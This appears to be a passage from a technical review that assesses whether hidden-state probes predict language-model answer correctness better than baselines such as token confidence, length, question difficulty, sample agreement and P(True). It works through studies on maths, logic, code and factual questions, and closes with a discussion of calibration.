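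The nested test also removes the unfair advantage of labels, because both classifiers learn from the same marked answers.

If the baseline contains only token confidence, the joint classifier can outperform it by recognizing hard questions, much as the probe in the earlier worked example scored well by recognizing topics. Adding measures of difficulty to the baseline removes most of that advantage. A near-zero gain from adding hidden states doesn't prove that they lack information, since a classifier with thousands of extra inputs and few training examples may overfit.

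When a dataset has several answers per question, researchers should also split and resample it by question. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so 400 answers to 100 questions carry less information than 400 answers to 400 questions. To get an interval for the gain, researchers draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each question drawn, and recompute the difference between the classifiers. They repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual answers usually makes the interval too narrow.

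### How reasoning and code change the baseline

Most of the studies that run this test or a similar one use maths, logic or coding problems. The model writes long solutions to these problems, which changes how well a low-compute baseline can predict errors.

Length helps predict errors because wrong solutions tend to be longer. Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026, version 4) includes a test on 170 GSM8K maths problems with four sampled solutions each. Three length features together predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.687, while three features based on token probabilities reached 0.569. A comparison with token confidence alone would have left out the stronger of these two easily computed signals.

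Token limits can distort the labels. A solution that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, even if the model would have reached the right answer. Kirin's original limit was 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 on 600 other problems, 747 of the 2,400 solutions were right but would have counted as wrong under the original procedure. These made up about four in five of the solutions that procedure would have labeled wrong, so a detector trained on such labels mostly learns to predict which solutions will run long.

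Models also tend to state their answer in the middle of the reasoning and repeat it at the end. On 510 logic questions, 56% of the answers that the marker could parse already contained the correct conclusion before the line reserved for the final answer. A probe placed just before that line may be checking a finished answer rather than predicting whether the model will succeed. Such a probe can still help decide whether to trust the answer, but it can't show that the model's errors are detectable before it answers.

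### A nested test at the final answer

Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe averages the hidden states over the text at three layers in each of the four loops, which gives 24,576 numbers. It then compresses these with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and applies logistic regression.

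On GSM8K, the length and confidence features together had an AUROC of 0.731, and the hidden states alone had 0.745, only 0.014 higher. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 over the length and confidence features (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112). The hidden states and the simpler features therefore carried partly different information about which answers were wrong, which comparing their separate AUROCs does not show.

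This is a clear gain, but the labels make it hard to interpret. Many of the "errors" were probably solutions that hit the length limit, as they were in the later rerun. The procedure also leaked information about correctness to the probe. Kirin cut each solution just before the reference number first appeared, to keep that number out of the probe's input. Solutions that never contained the number had no such early cut, so where the text ended depended on whether the model had found the right answer.

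### The first 48 tokens

To test whether the probe could forecast wrong answers, Kirin switched to a synthetic logic task. Each question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The proofs require applying rules two to four times. The model answered 599 new questions four times each, and the probe used only the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response.

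Kirin chose the 48-token cut-off without looking at the labels. This was the longest opening in which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, and text rules removed the answers that had. Kirin also fixed the rules and thresholds before generating any data, which is unusual in this field and makes it harder to pick a favourable result. The baseline was the mean and minimum log-probability of the same 48 tokens.

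The table gives the main results as AUROCs for each set of inputs. The "deep-proof" set contains 1,164 further questions that need three or four rule applications. "Ouro-Thinking" is a related version of the model.

| Test | Baseline inputs | Baseline | Hidden states | Joined | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, at the final answer | Length and confidence | 0.731 | 0.745 | 0.797 | 0.066 (0.021 to 0.112) |
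| Logic, 48 tokens | Confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Deep-proof logic, 48 tokens | Confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Deep-proof logic, 48 tokens | Confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Deep-proof logic, 32 tokens, Ouro-Thinking | Confidence and question features | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) |
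| GSM8K, 96 tokens | Confidence and problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |

The gain of 0.243, by far the largest in the table, and the gain in the next row effectively measure the probe's lead over the confidence features, not the benefit of combining the two. In both rows, the combined classifier scored the same as hidden states alone. Kirin traced this to the compression step, where PCA processed the confidence features together with 24,576 hidden-state numbers and gave the confidence features almost no weight. For the remaining logic tests, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards.

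A lead of 0.243 over token confidence is still informative, because confidence in the first 48 tokens barely predicted errors. Much of that text restates the facts and rules, which the model can copy with high confidence whether or not it will solve the problem.

### Adding question difficulty

Token confidence is a weak baseline partly because it doesn't reflect how hard the question is. On the 599-question set, proof depth and prompt length predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.686 without using the response. Adding them to the baseline cut the gain from hidden states to 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162.

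Kirin made that check after seeing the first result, then built the deep-proof set to test difficulty with a plan fixed in advance. The baseline combined token confidence with six question features: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. It scored 0.681, practically the same as the hidden states alone. Combining the baseline with the hidden states gave 0.734.

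The gain was 0.053, but the data fit both no gain and a gain of about 0.1. The interval is wide because only 59 of the 735 answers to the held-out questions were wrong. Whether it excluded zero depended on how the software broke ties when dividing the questions for cross-validation. Over 31 random tie orders, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

This baseline is stricter than any a real system could use, because no system knows the correct option in advance and few would know the depth of the proof. Kirin included the correct option because the hidden states already contained it to some extent. On 155 wrong answers from the 599-question set, a classifier trained to predict the model's eventual answer picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's own wrong option only 17% of the time.

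The right baseline therefore depends on the probe's purpose. If the goal is to show that hidden states contain information about this particular attempt, the baseline should include everything about the question. A company that only wants to flag risky answers may be satisfied with a probe that detects difficulty, as long as it has no easier way to measure difficulty.

### Two answers to the same question

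Comparing a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. The held-out answers in the deep-proof set included 73 such pairs, from 43 questions. The probe gave the correct answer higher confidence in 74% of them, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline did so in 52%, about chance. Scoring every answer with a classifier that had not trained on its question gave 237 pairs, and the probe ranked 71% of them correctly.

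This is better evidence that the hidden states add something to token confidence than the comparison across questions is. The added information may be fairly simple. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model reached its final answer sooner in the wrong response than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the rest. Nearly all of the final answers came after the 48 tokens the probe used, so it usually had no access to the answer. It may have been detecting openings that moved quickly towards a conclusion.

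If so, the same sign should be visible in the text. Kirin fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v3-large to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens, without access to Ouro's hidden states. On the deep-proof set, it ranked 72% of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the probe. Its AUROC across questions was 0.701, compared with the probe's 0.683. Even a classifier based on weighted counts of words and character sequences ranked 75% of the pairs correctly.

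The text models performed less consistently on the 599-question set. DeBERTa scored 0.770 with the original labels, about the same as the probe's 0.758. Its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, although this changed only 77 of 1,745 labels. The probe's score barely changed. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.552 with the original labels. The information may therefore be easier to extract from hidden states, even where the text also contains it.

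The within-question result did not clearly hold elsewhere. The probe correctly ranked 57% of 102 pairs on Ouro-Thinking and 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, and both intervals included 50%, the level expected by chance. The results also come from one author and one family of small models, and Kirin ran several of the most interesting checks, including the one on timing, after seeing the main results.

### When other samples are available

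Agreement between sampled answers is a much stronger baseline than token confidence. Kirin tested a baseline that used the length, log-probability and entropy of each finished answer, the question features, and the number of other samples that agreed with the answer. Adding the early probe, which used the first 48 tokens on the deep-proof set and the first 96 on GSM8K, made no measurable difference on either dataset. The error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over all cut-offs, changed by 0.0004 or less.

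The probe added information beyond agreement between samples. Among the logic answers that matched every other parseable sample, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so catching them could not change the overall error rate much. The probe could add more on a task where the model often repeats the same mistake. Its prediction is also available early in the response, long before four full samples are ready.

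### Long reasoning on hard maths problems

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports a much larger test. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each generated 144,000 reasoning traces on about 36,000 hard maths problems. The probe and the baseline both predicted whether the final answer would be right. The researchers held out whole problems for testing.

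The baseline was a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees. It used eleven features of the visible text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how many sentences there were.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Eleven text features, boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
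| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Gain from adding the probe to the boosted trees | 0.037 | 0.041 |

With so many problems, the intervals around the gains are less than 0.01 wide, so the probe almost certainly adds something to these features. The researchers had decided in advance to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline by at least 0.05, and it led by only about 0.035. If they had used only logistic regression for the text features, the lead would have been 0.059 and 0.071, enough to pass. The conclusion can therefore depend on which classifier the baseline uses.

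Adding the text features to the probe gives an AUROC of about 0.815 for the smaller model and 0.813 for the larger one, barely higher than the probe alone. The hidden states seem to contain nearly all the information about correctness that these features capture, plus a little more.

The information behind the probe's gain could also be available from the output. The baseline had no token probabilities, so some of the gain could reflect ordinary uncertainty. The probe was also a transformer with more than 15 million parameters that processed the hidden states of every step, while the baseline used only eleven summary numbers. A fine-tuned text classifier like Kirin's might have matched the probe. However, an error in the extraction code may have lowered the probe's performance, because in about half of the traces it took the final step's hidden state from an earlier step.

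Removing the influence of trace length, problem difficulty, problem source and answer form from the probe's score lowered its AUROC to 0.729 and 0.722. A good deal of the probe's success is therefore associated with these simple variables, but well over half of its advantage over guessing remains.

Length was an even harder baseline to beat when the task was to find the step that ruined a solution. The researchers located this step by restarting the model from many points in a trace and checking whether any attempt still succeeded. A rule that always picked the point a fixed fraction of the way through the trace came within two steps of the target 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find the step did so 46.3% of the time and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 0.026 under one training setting. Because the labels were noisy, these results do not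 show that the hidden states lack the information needed to find the step.

### Code before and after generation

Researchers can check whether code is correct by running tests, which avoids the problems of automatic marking. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

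Besides the side-by-side comparison with prompt length, Di Cicco added a control called residualization. He used a linear regression to predict each number in the hidden state from the prompt length, then subtracted the prediction from the actual value. A probe on what remained scored 0.842, so most of the signal is not linearly related to prompt length.

Task difficulty is a more plausible explanation, and Di Cicco's baselines don't include it. The tasks range from easy to hard, and the model solved 40% of them, so a probe that runs before the model writes any code could do well by recognizing the hard ones. The difficulty label that comes with each task, or a classifier trained on the problem text, would have been a stronger baseline than length. The 1,024-token limit may also have cut off some long programs that might otherwise have passed. The reported margin of ±0.008 reflects variation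 across splits of the same 444 tasks, and a new sample of tasks could change the result by several times that much.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of difficulty by comparing programs written for the same problem. They mainly studied diffusion language models, which fill in a partly masked text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. For DiffuCoder, a probe on the finished program had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, against 0.703 for the log-probability of the program.

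The probe thus had no consistent advantage, even though the comparison favoured it because Miglani and colleagues reported the layer with the highest test score and had no separate data for choosing it. The DiffuCoder result also comes from 95 attempts at 19 problems, so a difference of 0.004 is not meaningful.

The study found that the probe responds to more than programming style. After small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", the probe still separated those that passed from those that failed, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. But the study did not include a classifier that combined entropy with the probe. The two could be detecting different faulty programs, in which case using both would help even though neither outperforms the other.

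### Short factual questions

Kazei compared a probe with four classifiers based on the question, using short factual answers. The probe used the hidden state just before the answer. The classifiers used the words of the question, simple measurements such as its length and any year it mentioned, its subject area, and a category for its expected difficulty.

On Kazei's own benchmark, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points of accuracy overall. It led by 3.0 points on questions about events before the end of the model's training data, but trailed by 2.5 points on the obscure questions among them. Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best of only four baselines, so a margin of a point or two could arise without any real signal.

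With the same model, the probe did somewhat better on two public datasets, where Kazei balanced right and wrong answers. It led by 4.4 points on PopQA and 9.6 on TriviaQA. With Llama 3.2 3B, it led by 24.9 and 21.3 points. Model size does not explain the difference, because the probe led by only 5.8 points on PopQA with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters.

Llama's far more frequent refusals may explain part of the difference, since a probe can predict a refusal, but leaving them out reduced its leads only to 20.8 and 17.7 points. Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's training, in which its developers taught it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. That training could have made it easier for a linear probe to detect questions the model can't answer correctly. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the models differ in many other ways.

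None of Kazei's baselines includes token confidence. The results show that Llama's hidden state contains much more information about whether the answer is wrong than the question's wording does, but they don't show how much of that information is also in the token probabilities. The margins also compare separate classifiers, so a classifier that combined the hidden state with the baseline's inputs might have gained more than 3 points even for Qwen.

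### What labels add without hidden states

In the HaluBench audit, a classifier trained on log-probability features closed more than half of the gap between the raw average log-probability and the probes. Two studies of models available only through an online service give broader evidence of what such training can achieve.

In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers that combined output scores from two Gemini models and two GPT-4o models. The inputs for short answers and code included token probabilities, agreement among ten samples, and the model's own judgement of its answer. For long answers, they scored individual claims. The best classifier beat the best single score in 30 of 32 pairs of model and dataset, sometimes with as few as 100 labelled answers.

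On the five short-answer datasets, they also restricted which scores the classifier could use. Averaging their results over the 20 combinations of model and dataset gives the following:

| Scores available | Combinations where training helped | Average gain in AUROC over the best single score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 11 of 20 | 0.007 |
| Scores that need only text | 19 of 20 | 0.028 |
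| All scores | 18 of 20 | 0.031 |

Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score by its results on the test data, which makes it harder to beat. But they also picked the best of four ways to combine the scores, which favours the trained versions. The gains are modest, but a gain of 0.03 is more than half the 0.05 lead that Orgad and colleagues' probes had over the best output score on recall questions.

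Labels improve the token-probability classifier's result by only 0.007, so they seem unlikely to explain a large lead for a probe, which can also run on a single answer. This is evidence in favour of hidden states. But labels can help only if the inputs contain something to learn, and six summaries of token probability carry little information about a question's subject or difficulty, whereas a hidden state carries a great deal. To test the effect of labels properly, a baseline would also need features of the question, as in Kirin's test.

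The trained combinations also transferred well between datasets in the same field. When Chauhan and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as two sets of maths problems, the combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases. Its performance was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained and tested on the same dataset. They did not test transfer between fields, where correctness probes have performed worst.

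Training on labels helped less reliably in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026). Its "Stacked" classifiers combined token probabilities with measures of how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. The best version ranked first or tied for first in 11 of 26 model-dataset combinations and came within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20. For GPT-5.4, scores that needed no training ranked first or tied for first on six of seven datasets.

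The datasets had only 30 to 200 questions each, so the classifiers had at most 160 training examples. The GPT-5.4 service returned the probability of only one candidate token at each position, so the classifier could not use the entropy over alternatives. On every dataset, the best method's interval overlapped with at least one other method's. With so little data, a simple untrained score can be as good a choice as a classifier that must learn to weigh dozens of features.

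## Telling right from wrong answers to the same question

Recognizing hard questions or topics the model is weak on doesn't help a probe rank several answers to one question, because topic and difficulty are the same for every answer. Ranking them requires a score that depends on the answer itself, such as its probability, how often the model gives it, P(True), or the output of a probe on the answer's own tokens.

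If a probe ranks candidates better than every output score, the model may contain knowledge that its output doesn't show. But the probe can still use shortcuts, because two answers to the same question can differ in length, wording and how well known the name is. In Kirin's test on logic problems, a classifier that used only the visible text ranked such pairs about as well as the probe did.

### Knowledge as a share of pairs

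Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a definition of knowledge on this comparison. They collect plausible answers to a question, mark each one right or wrong, and score them all with the same method. Knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs where the right answer scores higher) / (right answers × wrong answers)

K is the AUROC within one question, except that a tie counts as zero instead of half. The two summary measures are the average K over questions and the number of questions with perfect knowledge, where K = 1. A score is "external" if it uses only token probabilities and "internal" if it can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

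One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | Probability adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
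| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so K is 3/8. P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score and ranks "Volvo" below "BMW". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

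### Testing for hidden knowledge

The main experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. Each model had about 1,700 test questions.

For each question, the model gave its most probable answer and 1,000 more sampled at temperature 1. The researchers added the reference answer on the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. Another language model marked the answers, and a check by hand found it was more than 99% accurate. The researchers dropped the roughly 8% of questions where every sampled answer was right.

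Gekhman and colleagues trained the linear probe on 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could probably answer. Each training pair had a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The right answer was the model's first choice, and they got the wrong one by sampling at temperature 2 until the model made a mistake. They wanted the probe to learn the difference between the two answers. They argue that if the right answers had come from questions the model knows the answer to and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, the probe might have learned only to recognize which questions the model can answer.

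The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four relations. Its lead over the best external score averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the lead was 12.5% for Qwen3 32B. These percentages are relative, so if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 14% lead would mean the probe ranked 57% of them correctly, and a 57% lead would mean 78.5%.

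P(True) was the best external score in every case. It is the main reason Llama's gap is small, since the probe beat the other two scores by considerably more. Llama can often identify a right answer that it is unlikely to write, so a study with answer probability as its only baseline would have reported much more hidden knowledge in Llama.

The probe doesn't seem to have memorized facts from its training set. The researchers used different entities in the training and test facts, and classifiers trained on the words of the question and answer scored about 50% on new pairs, which is what guessing would score.

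The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Gekhman and colleagues call the measured gap a lower bound because a better probe might find a larger one. But their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and they tested only three, none of them trained. A classifier trained on token probabilities and P(True), which would also count as external, might narrow the gap.

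### Right answers the model never gives

On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. Ranking by answer probability never put an unsampled reference answer first.

Some of these successes could be luck. With 20 distinct wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the reference answer first about 5% of the time, or on about 3% of all questions. The reference answer is also the only candidate the model didn't write, so it could differ from the others in style. Gekhman and colleagues report this comparison only for the probe and answer probability, so P(True) might also rank some of the same answers first.

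They also used each score to choose a final answer from the 1,000 samples. These are the shares of questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step (greedy) | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
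| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe beats majority vote by 1.7 points, which is small compared with the gaps in K. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but choosing answers by probe score raised its accuracy by only one point over greedy answers. The table also omits P(True), the strongest competing method in the ranking test.

A score with a higher K can be worse for selecting an answer. Suppose a question has two right answers and three wrong ones. A score that ranks them right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right has a K of 3/6, and its top-ranked answer is right. Another score that ranks them wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong has a K of 4/6, but its top-ranked answer is wrong.

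Selection is also harder than ranking pairs because the right answer has to score higher than every wrong one. If there are ten wrong answers and the right one has a 90% chance of outscoring each, it would come first only 35% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure would be somewhat higher because a right answer with a high score tends to outscore all the wrong ones.

### Choosing among 30 samples

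Orgad and colleagues ran a similar selection test on TriviaQA, Winobias and the maths problems. They sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one that their exact-answer probe rated most likely to be right. The benefit depended heavily on how the samples were distributed. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the accuracies were:

| Pattern among the 30 samples | Greedy | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe |
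|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at least half the time, with some errors | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| One right and one wrong answer, about equally common | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| More than ten different answers, the right one among them | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right at least once | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| All questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

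In three of the patterns, the probe beats the greedy answer by 33 to 46 points. In one case, Mistral was asked which star of the 1940 film "Down Argentina Way" became famous for extravagant hats. It answered Betty Grable 27 times and Carmen Miranda once, and the probe correctly picked Carmen Miranda.

Majority vote scores zero on that pattern by definition, because the most common answer there is always wrong. Sorting questions this way requires knowing the right answers, so a user would get the probe's overall gain of four points over majority vote. Where the model is usually right, the probe scores ten points lower than majority vote because it sometimes picks a rare wrong answer over a common right one.

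Even so, when the model usually repeats one wrong answer, the probe picks the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. A detector that simply picked common answers would almost never find it.

The overall gain over majority vote also depends on the dataset:

| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Mistral instruct | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
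| Llama base | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Llama instruct | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On TriviaQA, the average gain is less than one point. The gains are larger on Math and Winobias, where the probe may have learned something about the task from its labels.

### A probe that only matches majority vote

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their probe as poor at selecting answers, although it estimates the chance of a right answer well. They tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and kept the one with the highest probe score.

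The probe was more accurate than majority vote in three of the eight combinations of model and dataset, by at most 0.009, and less accurate in the other five, by at most 0.034. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the probe's accuracy was 0.778 and majority vote's was 0.771, while a perfect choice among the answers would have reached 0.879. Changing the layer didn't help, since all 40 of Qwen's layers gave accuracies between 0.748 and 0.778.

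Over all of Qwen's answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.948 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.848 across the four datasets. Among samples for the same question, its AUROC across the datasets was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. On each dataset, this was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the overall AUROC. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly recognizes which questions the model can answer. A reader who saw only the 0.948 could easily mistake it for an ability to spot wrong answers.

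### Probes that follow the model's own preference

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these probes detect an answer's mass rather than its correctness. An answer's mass is the total probability of everything the model could write that gives that answer. Right answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, so the probes appear to detect correctness.

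To separate the two, they trained probes on pairs of a right and a wrong answer from multiple-choice datasets. The right answer had much more probability mass than the wrong one in "aligned" pairs and much less in "conflict" pairs, but it was always labeled as right. On new questions, probes trained on aligned pairs chose the right answer more often than a baseline did, and probes trained on conflict pairs chose it less often. This held for all four models on all three datasets.

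Other probes were trained only on pairs of wrong options and learned to prefer the one with more mass. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-choice science questions, these probes picked the right option 70% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the baseline.

The baseline is the average log-probability of the option's tokens, which ranks options in the same order as perplexity. It scores each option without showing the model the others. Yu and colleagues instead measured probability mass by listing all the options and comparing the probabilities of their letters. They don't report how often the option with the most mass is right. If it is right about as often as the probe's choice, the probe offers no improvement over letting the model choose from the list.

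The experiment shows that a probe can learn to track mass, but it doesn't rule out a separate correctness signal in the hidden states. In conflict pairs, low mass separates the labels very well, so a linear classifier may not use a weaker correctness signal.

The results on GSM8K maths problems fit less well. Probes for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct selected one of 128 sampled solutions to each of 188 problems. The aligned probe selected a correct solution for 78.7% of problems, and the conflict probe for 70.7%. A probe that had only learned to prefer rare answers should do badly if most rare answers are wrong. But many problems may have had mostly correct samples, so the conflict probe's result is hard to judge without the accuracy of a random choice.

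### Why the results differ

The four studies made different choices at almost every step:

| Study | Candidates | Training answers | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | 1,000 samples plus the reference answer | A right and a wrong answer to the same question | P(True) |
| Orgad and colleagues | 30 samples | One answer per question | Majority vote |
| Xi and colleagues | 32 samples, each after written reasoning | About one answer per question | Majority vote |
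| Yu and colleagues | The dataset's options | Pairs chosen by their difference in mass | Average log-probability |

Much of the disagreement between these results disappears when probes are compared with the same baseline on the same kind of question. On factual questions, the average gain over majority vote is 1.7 points in Gekhman and colleagues' test, less than one point in Orgad and colleagues', and about zero in Xi and colleagues'. The gains of 30 points or more come from comparisons with greedy answers, on questions selected for their pattern of errors.

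The training answers probably matter too. Xi and colleagues' probe was trained on about one answer per question, so it could do well in training just by recognizing answerable questions. That would not work with Gekhman and colleagues' pairs, because both answers in a pair share a question. But Orgad and colleagues also trained on one answer per question, and their probe still found many rare right answers, so the training answers can't be the only cause. The probes also used different tokens. Orgad and colleagues used the exact answer token, while Xi and colleagues used the token just before the answer. Position may explain little, though, because Xi and colleagues tried seven positions, including the last answer token, and the token just before the answer was always close to the best.

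In Gekhman and colleagues' training pairs, the right answer is the model's first choice and the wrong one is often an unlikely sample, so the pairs are probably aligned in Yu and colleagues' sense. A probe trained on them could therefore have learned how much probability mass the model gives each answer. If so, it should roughly match majority vote, as Xi and colleagues' probe did. But Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked first an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples, and such an answer has very little mass when the model writes freely.

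Such an answer could still get a high probability when the model sees it in a list of options. The model would then be able to express this knowledge by recognizing the answer, which P(True) also measures. The best evidence for knowledge beyond what the model can recognize is that the probe outperformed P(True) in Gekhman and colleagues' ranking test. The natural next step would be to compare the probe with a trained version of P(True).

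### A good ranking doesn't give a cut-off

A user who gets a single answer needs to know whether to trust it, and a perfect ranking within each question isn't enough to decide that. In the Volvo example, the probe scored the right answers 0.465 and 0.080, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both. Suppose that on another question the right answer scores 0.95 and a wrong one 0.60. K is 1 on both questions, but any cut-off low enough to accept "Volvo" also accepts the wrong answer at 0.60.

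A result from Gekhman and colleagues' memorization check suggests the problem is real. The probe for Qwen3 32B was only 64% accurate at labeling single answers right or wrong, on a test set with equal numbers of each.

This may be partly because the probe learned from equal numbers of right and wrong answers to questions that the model could mostly answer. In the test, the three smaller models answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, and the training doesn't teach the probe to give low scores to every answer when the model can't answer the question. Setting a usable cut-off would require labelled answers both to questions the model can answer and to ones it can't, and a probe trained on those could again do well by recognizing hard questions.

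## Stated confidence, calibration and deciding when to abstain

A user who gets a single answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, and the easiest way to estimate this is to ask the model how confident it is. Probes usually give better probabilities than the model's stated confidence. But a score that ranks answers well can still be badly calibrated, and a small set of labelled answers is often enough to fix this. Part of a probe's advantage may therefore come from the labels used to train it, as in the comparisons of ranking.

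### A good ranking with the wrong numbers

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 85% confidence in another 100, of which 30 are right. Of the 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence in 4,900 and the two tie in 4,200. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.70. Calibration is very poor, because the stated confidence is too high by 0.25 in the first group and 0.55 in the second, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40.

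Anyone with the labels can replace every 95% with 70% and every 85% with 30%. The ECE on these answers drops to zero, and the AUROC stays at 0.70 because their order hasn't changed.

Researchers do this by fitting a curve to some labelled answers and applying it to new ones. Platt scaling uses a logistic regression whose only input is the stated confidence c:

recalibrated confidence = sigmoid(a · logit(c) + b), where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

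Temperature scaling uses the Platt scaling formula without b. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, so it can give two different scores the same value but cannot reverse their order. Platt scaling preserves the order exactly if a is positive, as it was for all 22 model-task pairs in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

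Recalibrating a model's confidence on labelled answers can greatly reduce its calibration error. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on half of the answers cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence on PopQA from 0.568 to 0.008 on the other half. Temperature scaling only cut it to 0.302, probably because it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, and this model is usually wrong on PopQA. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples were enough to substantially improve scores based on token probabilities in maths.

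A correctness probe gets much of its calibration during training, because its loss penalizes confident mistakes on labelled answers. Comparing its expected calibration error (ECE) with that of the model's raw stated confidence therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using hidden states from the benefit of training on labels. A fairer comparison would use labelled answers to recalibrate the stated confidence too.

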